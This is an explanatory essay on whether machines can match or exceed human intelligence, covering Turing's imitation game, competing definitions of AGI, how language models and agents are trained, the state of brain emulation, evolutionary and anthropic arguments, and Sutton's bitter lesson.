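# Can machines match and surpass human intelligence, and is it hard to do?

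## What matching and exceeding human intelligence would mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do what people do by thinking. Since the 1950s, its researchers have argued about whether a machine could match a person at every kind of intellectual work, whether it could then do better than any person, and how hard either would be. Some think this is impossible or very far off. Others think it needs no deep discovery, only more of what engineers already do, and a few of them suspect that the doubters don't want it to be true. A fair amount of the disagreement arises because people on all sides use the same few words, often with different meanings.

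### Turing's imitation game

The British mathematician Alan Turing gave the question the form that most people still know. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, found "Can machines think?" too vague to be worth discussing and put a game in its place. A man and a woman sit out of sight, and an interrogator types questions to them without knowing which is which. The man tries to make the interrogator guess wrong, and the woman tries to help. Now let a machine take the man's part. If the interrogator goes wrong about as often as before, the machine has done well. (Later in the paper a man plays the other part, which is closer to what people now call the Turing test: a machine, a person, and a judge who must tell them apart.)

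The interrogator can ask about anything that can be put into typed words. In Turing's example, the interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and the answer to a chess problem. The witness declines to write the sonnet, takes about half a minute over the sum and gets it wrong by a hundred, as a person might. Turing expected that by about 2000, computers would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning.

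Turing knew that his test was biased against machines. A man who tried to pass for a computer would give himself away at once by his slow arithmetic, and in the same way a machine might think well, but not as humans do, and fail. Turing replied that this objection doesn't matter if a machine passes. But passing can mislead too. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, points out that the test often shows how easy people are to fool, and that the language models of the time already passed some versions of it.

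### Copying, matching and exceeding

The lasting part of Turing's paper is its proposal to judge a machine by what it does. *Matching* human intelligence then means equalling human performance by any mechanism. A pocket calculator adds as well as any accountant, though nothing inside it resembles an accountant's brain. One possible mechanism is *brain emulation*, which would reproduce a particular brain's workings in a computer closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. If neuroscientists don't understand how the brain produces thought, that is an obstacle to emulation, but it leaves open whether a quite different machine could do the same work.

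Definitions have shifted in the same direction. Mark Gubrud, who first used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on military technology, required a system to rival the brain "in complexity and speed". Morris and colleagues drop that requirement. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, drops it too, and proposes scoring what a system accomplishes, regardless of how.

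Consciousness is left out for the same reason. Whether a machine feels anything is a serious but separate question. As far as anyone knows, a system could do every kind of intellectual work that people do without having an inner life, and many animals presumably have one even though they do little or no intellectual work. Morris and colleagues give a further, practical reason to leave consciousness out: scientists have no agreed way to tell whether a machine is conscious.

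A *superintelligence* is a machine that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early definition along these lines in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields where the machine must outperform the best humans, and left open what it is made of and whether it has experiences. He also ruled out companies and the scientific community. They do things that no single person could, but they aren't intellects, and nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition against a rush to build such systems, describes them in nearly the same way, as machines that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

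How good a machine is differs from how many things it is good at, though the two are easily confused. The science writer George Musser makes this distinction in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a *Scientific American* article of September 2026. The pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Chess programs have also long been better than every human player. Machines therefore exceeded people at particular tasks years ago, and the current dispute is about whether they can match or exceed people at nearly everything at once.

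### Rival definitions of AGI

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is a level of ability below superintelligence. The term loosely means a machine that performs at about human level across most kinds of intellectual work. This definition is enough for most purposes, but researchers have never agreed on a more precise one, and the ones they have proposed measure different things.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead compares AI with a single well-educated adult. It uses the theory of mental abilities that underlies most modern intelligence tests to divide intelligence into ten equally weighted abilities, such as general knowledge, reasoning, working memory and speed. It measures these with human tests adapted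 for AI systems, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

The ARC Prize organisation runs a series of *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of test tasks for comparing AI systems. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

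A machine could meet one of these definitions but not another. A system that does most paid work better than the people who now do it, but remembers nothing from one day to the next, would meet OpenAI's definition and fall short on the ten abilities. A machine exactly as able as one well-educated adult would have the ten abilities but not meet OpenAI's definition, since no such adult outperforms both surgeons and tax lawyers at their own work.

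Something like this has already happened with GPT-4. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued that the leading language models of that year, including GPT-4, were already AGI because they could work on a wide range of topics and tasks, including some they had not been directly trained to do. GPT-4 meets that definition but falls far short of the other, on which it scored 27%. Morris and colleagues put the same generation of models at the lowest of five levels, "Emerging AGI", which covers systems that do most tasks about as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. The next level, "Competent AGI", requires doing most cognitive tasks at least as well as the median skilled adult. The top level, superintelligence, requires outperforming every human.

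More facts would not necessarily settle such a disagreement. Musser quotes Agüera y Arcas as still holding that "We got AGI when we started to have language", because people can ask a model that has mastered language to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, another long-standing AGI researcher, says that today's machines don't qualify, because a truly intelligent system would learn much better from much less data and would not need to be trained on the whole internet first. Each could accept the other's description of the models, since both know roughly how much text the models are trained on and what they can do afterwards. They disagree about whether "general intelligence" means having a broad range of abilities or being able to acquire abilities from little data.

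Even "human level" can be defined in different ways. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing a system with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school, and they distinguish a system that beats the median person on all ten mental faculties they list from one that reaches the 99th percentile on all ten. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that a claim of AGI has no definite meaning until someone states the tasks, the measure of success and the resources allowed. The wording of a definition can change a forecast by decades. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, cites expert surveys with a median date of 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and of 2116 for the full automation of labour, although many readers would take those for the same event.

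### Three questions, and three senses of "hard"

Under any definition, "Can machines do it?" combines three questions. The first is whether any machine could do it, given any amount of time and money. Turing deliberately asked only this question, whether "there are imaginable computers which would do well", and not whether the computers of 1950 would. The second is whether it is feasible with computing power, data and money that somebody could actually obtain. The third is whether it will happen within years.

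Something can be possible in principle but not feasible. A computer could in principle play perfect chess by the simple method of working through every possible game before each move, but there are far too many games for any computer ever to finish. Feasibility is also separate from timing. As Bostrom observed, a study of what is physically feasible shows at best what will happen if people want it to happen, not when. So a proof that machine intelligence is possible is no evidence that it is near, and it could be possible even if there is good reason to expect a long wait.

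The word "hard" is also ambiguous. A task may be hard because it needs a scientific idea that nobody has had yet. It may be hard because it needs more computation than anyone has available, even though the method is known, as with breaking a good modern cipher by trying every key. Or it may be hard only because it takes a long time, as building a medieval cathedral did even with known methods and enough stone.

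Each kind of difficulty requires different evidence. Someone who believes that an idea is missing should give only a little weight to bigger computers, and should expect progress to stall until somebody has the idea, which could happen soon or never. If the obstacle is computation, one can try to estimate how many operations the task needs and compare that with how many the world's computers can supply. If the obstacle is only time, the record of past progress is probably the best guide.

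### How a large language model is made and put to work

Most of the current argument is about *large language models*, which are neural networks trained to predict text and then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. A neural network is, in effect, a huge mathematical formula with billions of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts.

Developers start with *pre-training*, which uses an enormous collection of text, including web pages, books and computer code. Software cuts the text into short pieces, each a word or part of a word, and gives the network a passage with the continuation hidden. The network assigns a probability to every piece that might come next. The software then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next piece more probable, and repeats the process over trillions of pieces of text. Developers don't enter rules of grammar or lists of facts,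 but a network will predict the next line of a worked chemistry problem better if it has learned some chemistry. Agüera y Arcas's case for the generality of these models, as Musser presents it, rests on the idea that predicting text well takes considerable knowledge of the world.

After pre-training, a network continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further, usually on examples of good answers and then by *reinforcement learning*. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program that has to pass certain checks. A person or a piece of software scores each attempt, and the training process adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem, as long as a person or program can recognise a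 solution. According to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of that year's international expert report, improvements increasingly come from this later training.

On its own, the finished model only produces output such as text. Developers turn it into an *agent* by connecting it to an ordinary program, often called a harness. A person sets a goal, and the model writes an action, such as a command to run or a button to click. The harness carries out the action and returns the result, which the model uses to write its next action. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model outputs a message that the job is done. The weights normally stay fixed throughout, so new information is stored only in the session record or in the model's notes. It is lost if those are lost, which helps explain the zeros for long-term memory.

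The harness can greatly affect a model's score. In September 2026 ARC Prize published tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small, unfamiliar games without instructions. The model's best score was 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when the harness also preserved its reasoning between requests. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, tools included, though they concede that this is a little like deciding that a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

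### Where things stand in December 2026

AI agents now operate ordinary computers and complete many kinds of professional tasks. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched GPT-6 Astra in September with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". OpenAI says the model can lay out a printed circuit board and draft a tax return from a wage statement (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). The company also rates it as potentially able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected computer systems without step-by-step human guidance.

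Astra's benchmark scores are high but uneven. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, where a model has to automate a workflow of many steps. In September OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says that a stronger, unreleased model generated the proof and that it then used Astra to formalise and verify it. The proof was still subject to independent scrutiny when AGI Society reported this on 10 September. Yet according to the expert report that Heise covered earlier in the year, general-purpose systems still failed at tasks as simple as counting objects.

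People draw different conclusions from all this. Some hold that the human brain, a physical object that evolved without a designer, proves that a thinking machine is possible. Some of them add that simple learning methods and more computing power will be enough to build one. Others argue that no machine could ever think, even in principle. Still others accept that it is possible but calculate that learning human-like thought from data would take more computation than anyone could supply. Another group of sceptics accepts the goal but thinks that today's systems lack something essential, such as the ability to keep learning from experience. People who expect machines to match us disagree about how far beyond the human level intelligence can go. Some of them believe that sceptics doubt machines mostly because they are unwilling to accept that human minds are not special.

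## The brain as proof that it can be done

The shortest argument that a machine could match human intelligence starts from something that already has it:

1. The human brain is a physical system.
2. The workings of that system produce human intelligence.
3. Whatever one physical system does, another could in principle do too.
4. So a machine could in principle do what human intelligence does.

People who argue this way often compare thinking with flying. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who pointed out that birds, bats and insects showed that flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane.

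A second brain, assembled cell by cell in a laboratory, would satisfy the third premise, but nobody would call it a computer. The argument therefore gives good reason to think that an artefact as intelligent as a person is physically possible, but it leaves open whether a digital computer could be one.

### Chalmers's argument from emulation

The philosopher David Chalmers closes most of this gap with brain emulation. The argument in Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, goes roughly like this:

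1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If they emulate it, there will be artificial intelligence of at least human level.
4. So, unless something gets in the way, there will be such an intelligence before long.

Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws, as the parts of a heart do, and "before long" to mean within centuries. The possible obstacles are disasters, lack of interest, and deliberate prevention. Chalmers supports the premise about emulation partly by arguing from physics that if a computer can simulate very small physical processes as closely as anyone likes, then with enough power it can simulate anything made of them.

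Critics of machine intelligence reject different parts of the argument from the brain. The philosopher J.R. Lucas denied that the brain is merely a machine, citing Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose accepted that the brain may be a mechanism but denied that any computer could emulate it. John Searle and Ned Block allowed that a computer could emulate the brain but denied that the emulation would therefore have a mind.

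Chalmers thinks that all these objections fail, but he also has a quicker reply that doesn't require refuting them. Penrose believes that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures, and Dreyfus that it doesn't work by following rules on symbols. Even if they are right, Chalmers replies, engineers could build something that uses the same processes as the brain, since the argument never required an ordinary computer. If Penrose is right, a machine could still match us, but faster chips of the present kind would not bring it any closer.

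In answer to Searle and Block, Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone, much as Turing did. A system that produces superintelligent outputs will transform the world whether or not it understands anything.

Neither reply works against someone who thinks that a non-physical mind steers the brain. On that view the brain isn't a complete mechanism, so a copy of its physical parts might not behave like a person. Chalmers is sympathetic to some kinds of dualism about consciousness but finds little evidence for this strong kind. The alternatives also give little reason to think that consciousness does something no machine could reproduce. Chalmers still doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled.

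A perfect emulation would only match the person it copied. Chalmers notes that, beyond a certain point, emulating the same brain more accurately doesn't make it cleverer. Getting beyond the human level would require a further step, such as running the emulation faster, running many copies together, or altering it.

### How far emulation has got

The premise that people will be able to emulate a brain is partly a forecast about neuroscience, and one can check the field's progress. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, survey the field and distinguish a simulation, which gives the same outputs as the brain, from an emulation, which gives them for the same internal reasons. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions,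 it would probably invent one. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

The roundworm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and has some 300 neurons. In 1986, after 15 years of work, much of it spent tracing cells by hand on printed images, biologists published its *connectome*, a map of which neurons connect to which. They have since mapped about ten individual worms, but nobody has a program that does everything a worm does. In BAAIWorm (2024), one of the fullest attempts, a model of 136 neurons drives a simulated body with 96 muscles, and the virtual worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real one would. The model still lacks the other neurons and the rest of the worm's behaviour. In 2011 David Dalrymple, who was working on simulating the worm at MIT, wrote "I would be Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020. Asterisk's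 *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* reported that it was still open in 2025.

The fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, according to *Research Report*, the survey's online edition. Maps of the fly's nervous system have improved quickly. Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome* covers all the neurons in a single male fly's brain and nerve cord, which does the job of our spinal cord. In June 2026, a team led by laboratories at Harvard and Princeton published another map of both, covering a nervous system of around 160,000 neurons, according to Business News This Week's *Researchers Publish First Complete Connectome of Fruit Fly Brain and ‘Spinal Cord’*.

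Simulations of the fly are cruder than the maps. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault describes one that Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. They gave every neuron identical properties and set the strength of each connection by counting its synapses, the junctions between cells, and multiplying by one constant for the whole brain. The simulation still produced some simple behaviours when they artificially activated the neurons that sense sugar. In September 2026, videos of virtual flies playing computer games spread online. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined how the videos were made and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". The fly playing Beat Saber had been trained heavily on one track of the game, made little use of what it saw, and couldn't play other tracks.

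A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons. The largest piece anyone has mapped in detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, with roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging an entire mouse brain would cost $200–300 million, and paying people to correct the computer's tracing another $7–21 billion. Newer software makes far fewer errors and, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, has cut the cost of correction to about that of imaging. The human brain has 86 billion neurons. The largest piece mapped in detail is also about a cubic millimetre, and people have fully checked 104 of its cells.

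Even a perfect map of the wiring would lack information a modeller needs. It gives the number of connections between two neurons, but Mineault explains that it doesn't show how strong each connection is, how long a signal takes to cross it, or how easily the receiving cell fires. Neurons also influence one another through chemicals that spread outside the synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers stimulated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs. Because of these chemicals, the signals often didn't travel as the wiring suggested.

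Researchers have to record living brains to fill in what the map lacks, and so far no one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once at single-cell resolution. In the worm, the most anyone has recorded is about half. One group trained networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict the worm's neural activity about 20 seconds ahead. They estimated that predicting about two minutes ahead would require recordings from about 8,400 worms.

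Researchers have had a worm's wiring diagram for forty years and still have no working emulation. This poor record should lower confidence that emulation of a human brain is near, but it is much weaker evidence that emulation is impossible. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on the problem. An ordinary home computer has ample power to simulate a worm, but researchers still lack many of the measurements they need, and this is the main obstacle. Emulation is also only one possible route to matching human intelligence.

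### The argument from evolution

A different argument looks at how the brain came about. Natural selection has no foresight and no understanding of what it produces, yet it produced us. Engineers do have foresight, so perhaps they can do it too, and faster. Shulman and Bostrom found this thought in both Moravec and Chalmers and separated two arguments that people tend to run together. The first is what they call the argument from problem difficulty:

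1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution managed that, the task was "non-hard" for evolution.
3. If the task was non-hard for evolution, then engineers won't find it extremely difficult to build a machine of human-level intelligence.
4. If they don't find it extremely difficult, they will probably succeed before too long.
5. So engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before too long.

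"Non-hard" describes a world in which small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life eventually evolve comparable intelligence. In the opposite case, workable designs are so rare that evolution needs extraordinary luck to find one.

The other argument keeps the first two premises but makes no general claim about how clever engineers are. The idea is to rerun evolution on a computer with *genetic algorithms*, programs that generate many variants of a design, score them, keep the best, alter those slightly and repeat. If evolution could produce intelligence without much luck, and computers become fast enough to repeat the relevant part of its search, then the rerun should produce intelligence too. We can use arithmetic to assess whether computers can become that fast.

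### What a rerun would cost

Shulman and Bostrom count only the evolution of nervous systems, because engineers who have electricity don't need to reinvent the chemistry of cells. About 10¹⁹ insects (a 1 followed by 19 zeros) are alive at a time. If each had 10⁵ neurons, as a fruit fly does, they would have 10²⁴ in total, which is a generous estimate. Allowing for all other animals raises the total to about 10²⁵, of which humans contribute very little.

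The next figure is the computing power needed to simulate one neuron, measured in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations a computer does per second. A very simple model needs about 1,000 FLOP/s, and a realistic model of the cell's electrical behaviour about 1.2 million. Models that treat the different parts of the cell separately need thousands of times more than the realistic model, while models that lump neurons together need hundreds of times less than the simplest one. Finally, the rerun has to simulate a billion years in one year, so it must run a billion times faster than real time.

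The paper's answer is a computer that sustains between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s for a year. Multiplying its stated figures gives about 10³⁴ at the lower end, but the difference matters little in a range this wide. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Computers were then getting ten times faster about every 6.7 years. A century at that rate would make them about 10¹⁵ times faster, which is just short of even the lowest estimate.

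There are good reasons to expect that a rerun of evolution could need less computation. Natural selection favors whatever leaves more descendants, and the benefits of a bigger brain often don't justify the extra food and longer childhood it requires. Much selection is for other traits, such as resistance to parasites. Lethal mutations keep recurring because nothing prevents them. A programmer could select for problem-solving alone and set tests that get steadily harder. Shulman and Bostrom say these savings might come to 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and that they know of no good way to tell which. But their total leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings. A rerun would be infeasible if intelligence could only evolve in a physically exact copy of the natural world, though they see little reason to think such a copy is necessary.

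They conclude that the rerun probably can't support the argument, and given these figures, that seems right. The same figures also somewhat weaken the argument from problem difficulty. Evolution may have been blind, but it acted on something like 10²⁵ neurons for hundreds of millions of years, and a search on that scale could find things that are very hard to find. So we need a separate reason to think that human engineers search much better. Shulman and Bostrom point out that anyone confident enough of that wouldn't need evolution as evidence.

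### The planets where nobody is looking

Both arguments also depend on evolution not having needed extraordinary luck to produce intelligence. Its success on Earth doesn't show this, because we could only be asking the question in a place where it had succeeded, however unlikely that was.

Suppose a billion planets have life. If intelligence evolves easily, perhaps one planet in ten produces a civilisation, for a total of 100 million. If it is hard to evolve, perhaps one in ten million does, for a total of about 100. In both cases, scientists in every civilisation will find that evolution produced intelligence on their planet, because the planets where evolution failed have no scientists. In the hard case, someone could reason that intelligence can't be very difficult to produce because blind evolution produced it, and they would be wrong despite having the same evidence we have.

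This is an *observation selection effect*, meaning that the way we get the evidence guarantees what we will find. It threatens the argument from evolution but not the one from emulation, because neuroscientists can study the brain however unlikely it was to evolve.

How much the effect weakens the argument depends on what you should conclude from the fact that you exist, which is still unsettled. Philosophers have two leading rules for this. Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption*, you reason as though you were picked at random from all the actual observers of some suitable kind, such as evolved intelligent beings. In the example, every such observer sees the same thing whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve, so our own evolution is no evidence either way, and someone who started at even odds stays there.

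Under the *Self-Indication Assumption*, you should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, other things being equal. The easy case has a million times as many civilisations as the hard one. If the civilisations are all about the same size and in a position like ours, even odds become a million to one in favour of the easy case.

The Self-Indication Assumption would rescue the argument from evolution, but many people will be suspicious of it. In Shulman and Bostrom's example of hard intelligence, intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Even if biologists had evidence that made this a trillion trillion times more probable than the alternative that intelligence evolves easily, someone who followed the assumption should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve. And if they initially gave any chance at all to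 the universe containing infinitely many observers like us, they should become certain that it does.

The rule doesn't favour the view that intelligence evolves as easily as possible, either. If civilisations arose quickly almost everywhere, fewer of them would find themselves, as we do, on a planet 4.5 billion years old with no sign of anyone else. The rule therefore still allows intelligence to be much rarer than once per solar system.

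### Crows, octopuses and the age of the Earth

Anyone who prefers the Self-Sampling Assumption has to look at natural history in more detail. The selection effect guarantees that we'll find intelligence and everything it required in our own ancestry, but not that any trait evolved more than once. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of someone who thinks it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% or on 100% of planets with observers like us. Observers can exist without echolocation, so discovering bats makes the second possibility 100 times as probable as the first.

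Animal intelligence works in the same way. Our last common ancestor with the octopus lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless developed large nervous systems, good memories and some use of tools. Our line separated from that of crows about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, are another case. Evolution apparently got from very simple nervous systems to learning, memory and tool use several times, so this probably didn't require a very unlikely event.

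In a set of lecture slides, Shulman lists three remaining possibilities: human-level intelligence is fairly easy to evolve, the last step up from a chimpanzee, crow or octopus is hard, or the common ancestor had, by great luck, a kind of brain that was easy to extend. Eyes show how the ancestor might matter, because they evolved in many lineages with very different anatomy but all use the same family of light-sensitive proteins, inherited from a shared ancestor. The common ancestor, a wormlike creature, also had neurons already. We can't learn much from the absence of a second species as intelligent as ours, because the first to evolve takes over the planet and wipes out its nearest rivals.

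The timing of evolution gives further, mixed evidence about how hard intelligence is to produce. The physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligence took about four billion years to appear on Earth, which is of the same order as the whole period for which Earth can support life. Carter took that period to be about 10 billion years, and later estimates of about 5.5 billion bring the two even closer. There is no obvious reason why the typical time to evolve intelligence should be close to how long a planet stays habitable, and it could easily be far shorter or far longer. If it were far shorter, we would expect to have appeared much earlier. Carter concluded that it is probably far longer, and that planets like ours usually become uninhabitable before intelligence evolves.

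But the same reasoning limits how many lucky breaks we can have had. The economist Robin Hanson compares evolution to a burglar who has one hour to open a series of locks, in a world where we hear only about the burglars who succeed. Some of the locks would normally take ten hours, and others a million years. In the successful burglaries, these hard locks all take about the same time, because a burglar who spent more than an hour on any of them would have failed. Successful burglars therefore open the hard locks at roughly even intervals, with about one more interval left at the end of the hour.

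By later estimates, the time available on Earth is about 5.5 billion years, of which about 1.1 billion remain, so the number of hard steps is probably not much above five. The chance of completing *n* hard steps by time *t* grows as *t* to the power *n*. Among planets that complete all the steps in the time available, the share that finish within the first four fifths of it is therefore 0.8 to the power *n*. That share is 21% for seven steps, the figure Hanson obtained, about 1% for twenty, and roughly two in ten billion for a hundred.

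This limits how many hard steps there were but not how hard each was, so a single step could have been almost arbitrarily improbable. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one hard step is likely to have happened since our lineage split from the chimpanzees' about six million years ago, because that period is only roughly a thousandth of the available time. However, the model can miss some obstacles. If nervous systems usually evolve quickly but mostly in versions that can't be extended, and the first version occupies every niche, then most planets never produce human-level intelligence, yet the timing on those that do looks normal.

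Shulman and Bostrom find the evidence mixed under the Self-Sampling Assumption, with perhaps moderate support for the view that intelligence isn't extremely hard to evolve. If evolution did get lucky, much of that luck could have come before brains existed, in the origin of life or of complex cells, and engineers don't have to repeat those steps. It would be more worrying if the lucky step was the neuron itself. Computer models of single neurons already predict their behaviour well, but they might be missing some small detail that matters.

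## Why simple methods and more computing power might be enough

The brain and its evolution are reasons to think that a thinking machine is possible. Some engineers also think that building one shouldn't be very hard. In their view, people already have most of the ideas they need, and the ideas are simple. Until recently people lacked the computing power, but it gets cheaper every year.

### The bitter lesson

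The best-known statement of this view is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and found the same pattern in one field after another. Researchers built what they knew about a problem into their programs, which helped at first and which they enjoyed doing. Then progress levelled off, and eventually a cruder method that could use far more computing power overtook theirs.

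The machine that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied mainly on searching very deeply through possible moves and replies. Many researchers had tried instead to give computers a strong player's understanding of the game, and they complained that this was "brute force" and that people don't play chess that way. Go followed some 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves, which taught them to estimate how good a position was. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical programs that did much more calculation beat programs full of knowledge about words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In vision, programmers used to tell computers to look for edges and simple solid shapes. Neural networks now learn what to look for from examples, and do much better.

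Sutton's explanation is mostly economic. Computing power hardly changes during a typical research project, so researchers improve their results by adding human knowledge to their programs. Over a slightly longer period, computation becomes so much cheaper that methods able to use more of it do better. Sutton names two such methods, search and learning. He also thinks the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so programmers should build in only methods for discovering them.

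When two approaches compete, this history is a good reason to bet on the one that can use more computation. But it doesn't show how much computation human-level ability would take, and someone could accept the whole essay and still think it would take more than the world will ever have. Sutton also chose the four fields, and in all of them someone found a method that could use more computation. The winning programs also relied on some human design. For example, vision networks still use convolution, which their designers built in so that the networks apply the same pattern detector to every part of an image.

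People often cite the essay as a reason to build ever larger language models, but Sutton isn't sure that these models fit its argument. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that language models use massive computation but also take in a great deal of human knowledge, from text that will run out. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another example of the bitter lesson.

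Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and add learning from experience later. Sutton replied that nothing rules this out, but in practice researchers who start from human knowledge have always got locked into it. AlphaZero, which learned Go without human games, was better than its predecessor AlphaGo, which was already superhuman. The disagreement may be narrower than it sounds, because developers already train language models partly by reinforcement learning, and Sutton accepts that a model looking for a mathematical proof has the kind of goal he wants. He also now calls the lesson "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" rather than a law, and it needn't hold for the next 70 years. He still expects researchers to understand intelligence eventually and go on to superintelligence.

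### How long is the recipe?

The programmer John Carmack, who helped create the video game *Doom*, expects the program for AGI to be short. He defines AGI as an agent that can learn any task a human can. In Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*, an interview from February 2023, he estimated that it would take "a few tens of thousands of lines of code", which one person could write. By comparison, the Chrome browser has 20 to 30 million lines. He bases his view on DNA and on the core code of systems such as GPT-3, an early large language model, which is only thousands of lines long.

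The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, so it takes 2 bits to record:

3.1 × 10⁹ × 2 bits = 6.2 × 10⁹ bits ≈ 775 million bytes

A person's two copies of the genome are nearly identical, so the second adds little information. The inherited design for an entire human body therefore fits in less than 800 megabytes, about as much as an hour of video. Carmack puts the brain's share at about 40 megabytes.

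The brain's neurons have perhaps 100 trillion connections, or about 16,000 for every bit in the genome. The genome is too small to specify each connection, so it can only hold compact rules for growing a brain and for changing it through experience.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, has another reason to think that the rules are general. In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview from November 2025, he points out that people learn mathematics and programming well, though our ancestors did neither. He grants that evolution may have given us a lot of ready-made skill in seeing and moving, but concludes that people are probably good at learning because of something fundamental rather than a complicated stock of inherited knowledge.

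One objection is that DNA does nothing by itself. It needs a cell to read it, a body with senses, and years of upbringing among people who already know things. If these supply much of the design, 775 megabytes is far too low an estimate of its size. Similarly, ten lines of code can do a great deal if they call on a large library, and Carmack concedes that the short programs he mentions run on a big framework of other software.

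The objection about cells has a fairly good reply. The genome describes most of a cell's machinery, and yeast cells share much of that machinery, so little of it can be specific to intelligence. Bodies mainly supply experience, which a machine can get from cameras, text or simulations.

Culture is harder to explain by trial-and-error learning alone. Drawing on the work of the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, Patel argued to Sutton that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic, from making the bait to preparing the meat so that it doesn't poison anyone. People copy their elders and make small changes, and the knowledge builds up over many generations. Sutton agreed, but called this a small addition to the trial-and-error learning that we share with other animals. He said that someone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

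That seems hasty, since squirrels have learned by trial and error for millions of years without making a semiconductor. A better reply is that people have written down much of their culture, so a machine can learn it without growing up among us. Language models learn it this way, but that is also why Sutton doubts them, so he can't easily use this reply himself.

The upper limit on the inherited design therefore holds up reasonably well. But it is a weaker argument that the problem is easy than it looks, because something short can be very hard to find. Nobody could guess a password of 20 random characters in the lifetime of the universe, for example. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to find the brain's 40 megabytes. Carmack's own figure of 40 megabytes is also equivalent to a million lines of code at 40 characters a line, perhaps 30 times as many as he expects. He says that DNA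 is "not tightly coded", which may be true, but nobody knows how far it would compress.

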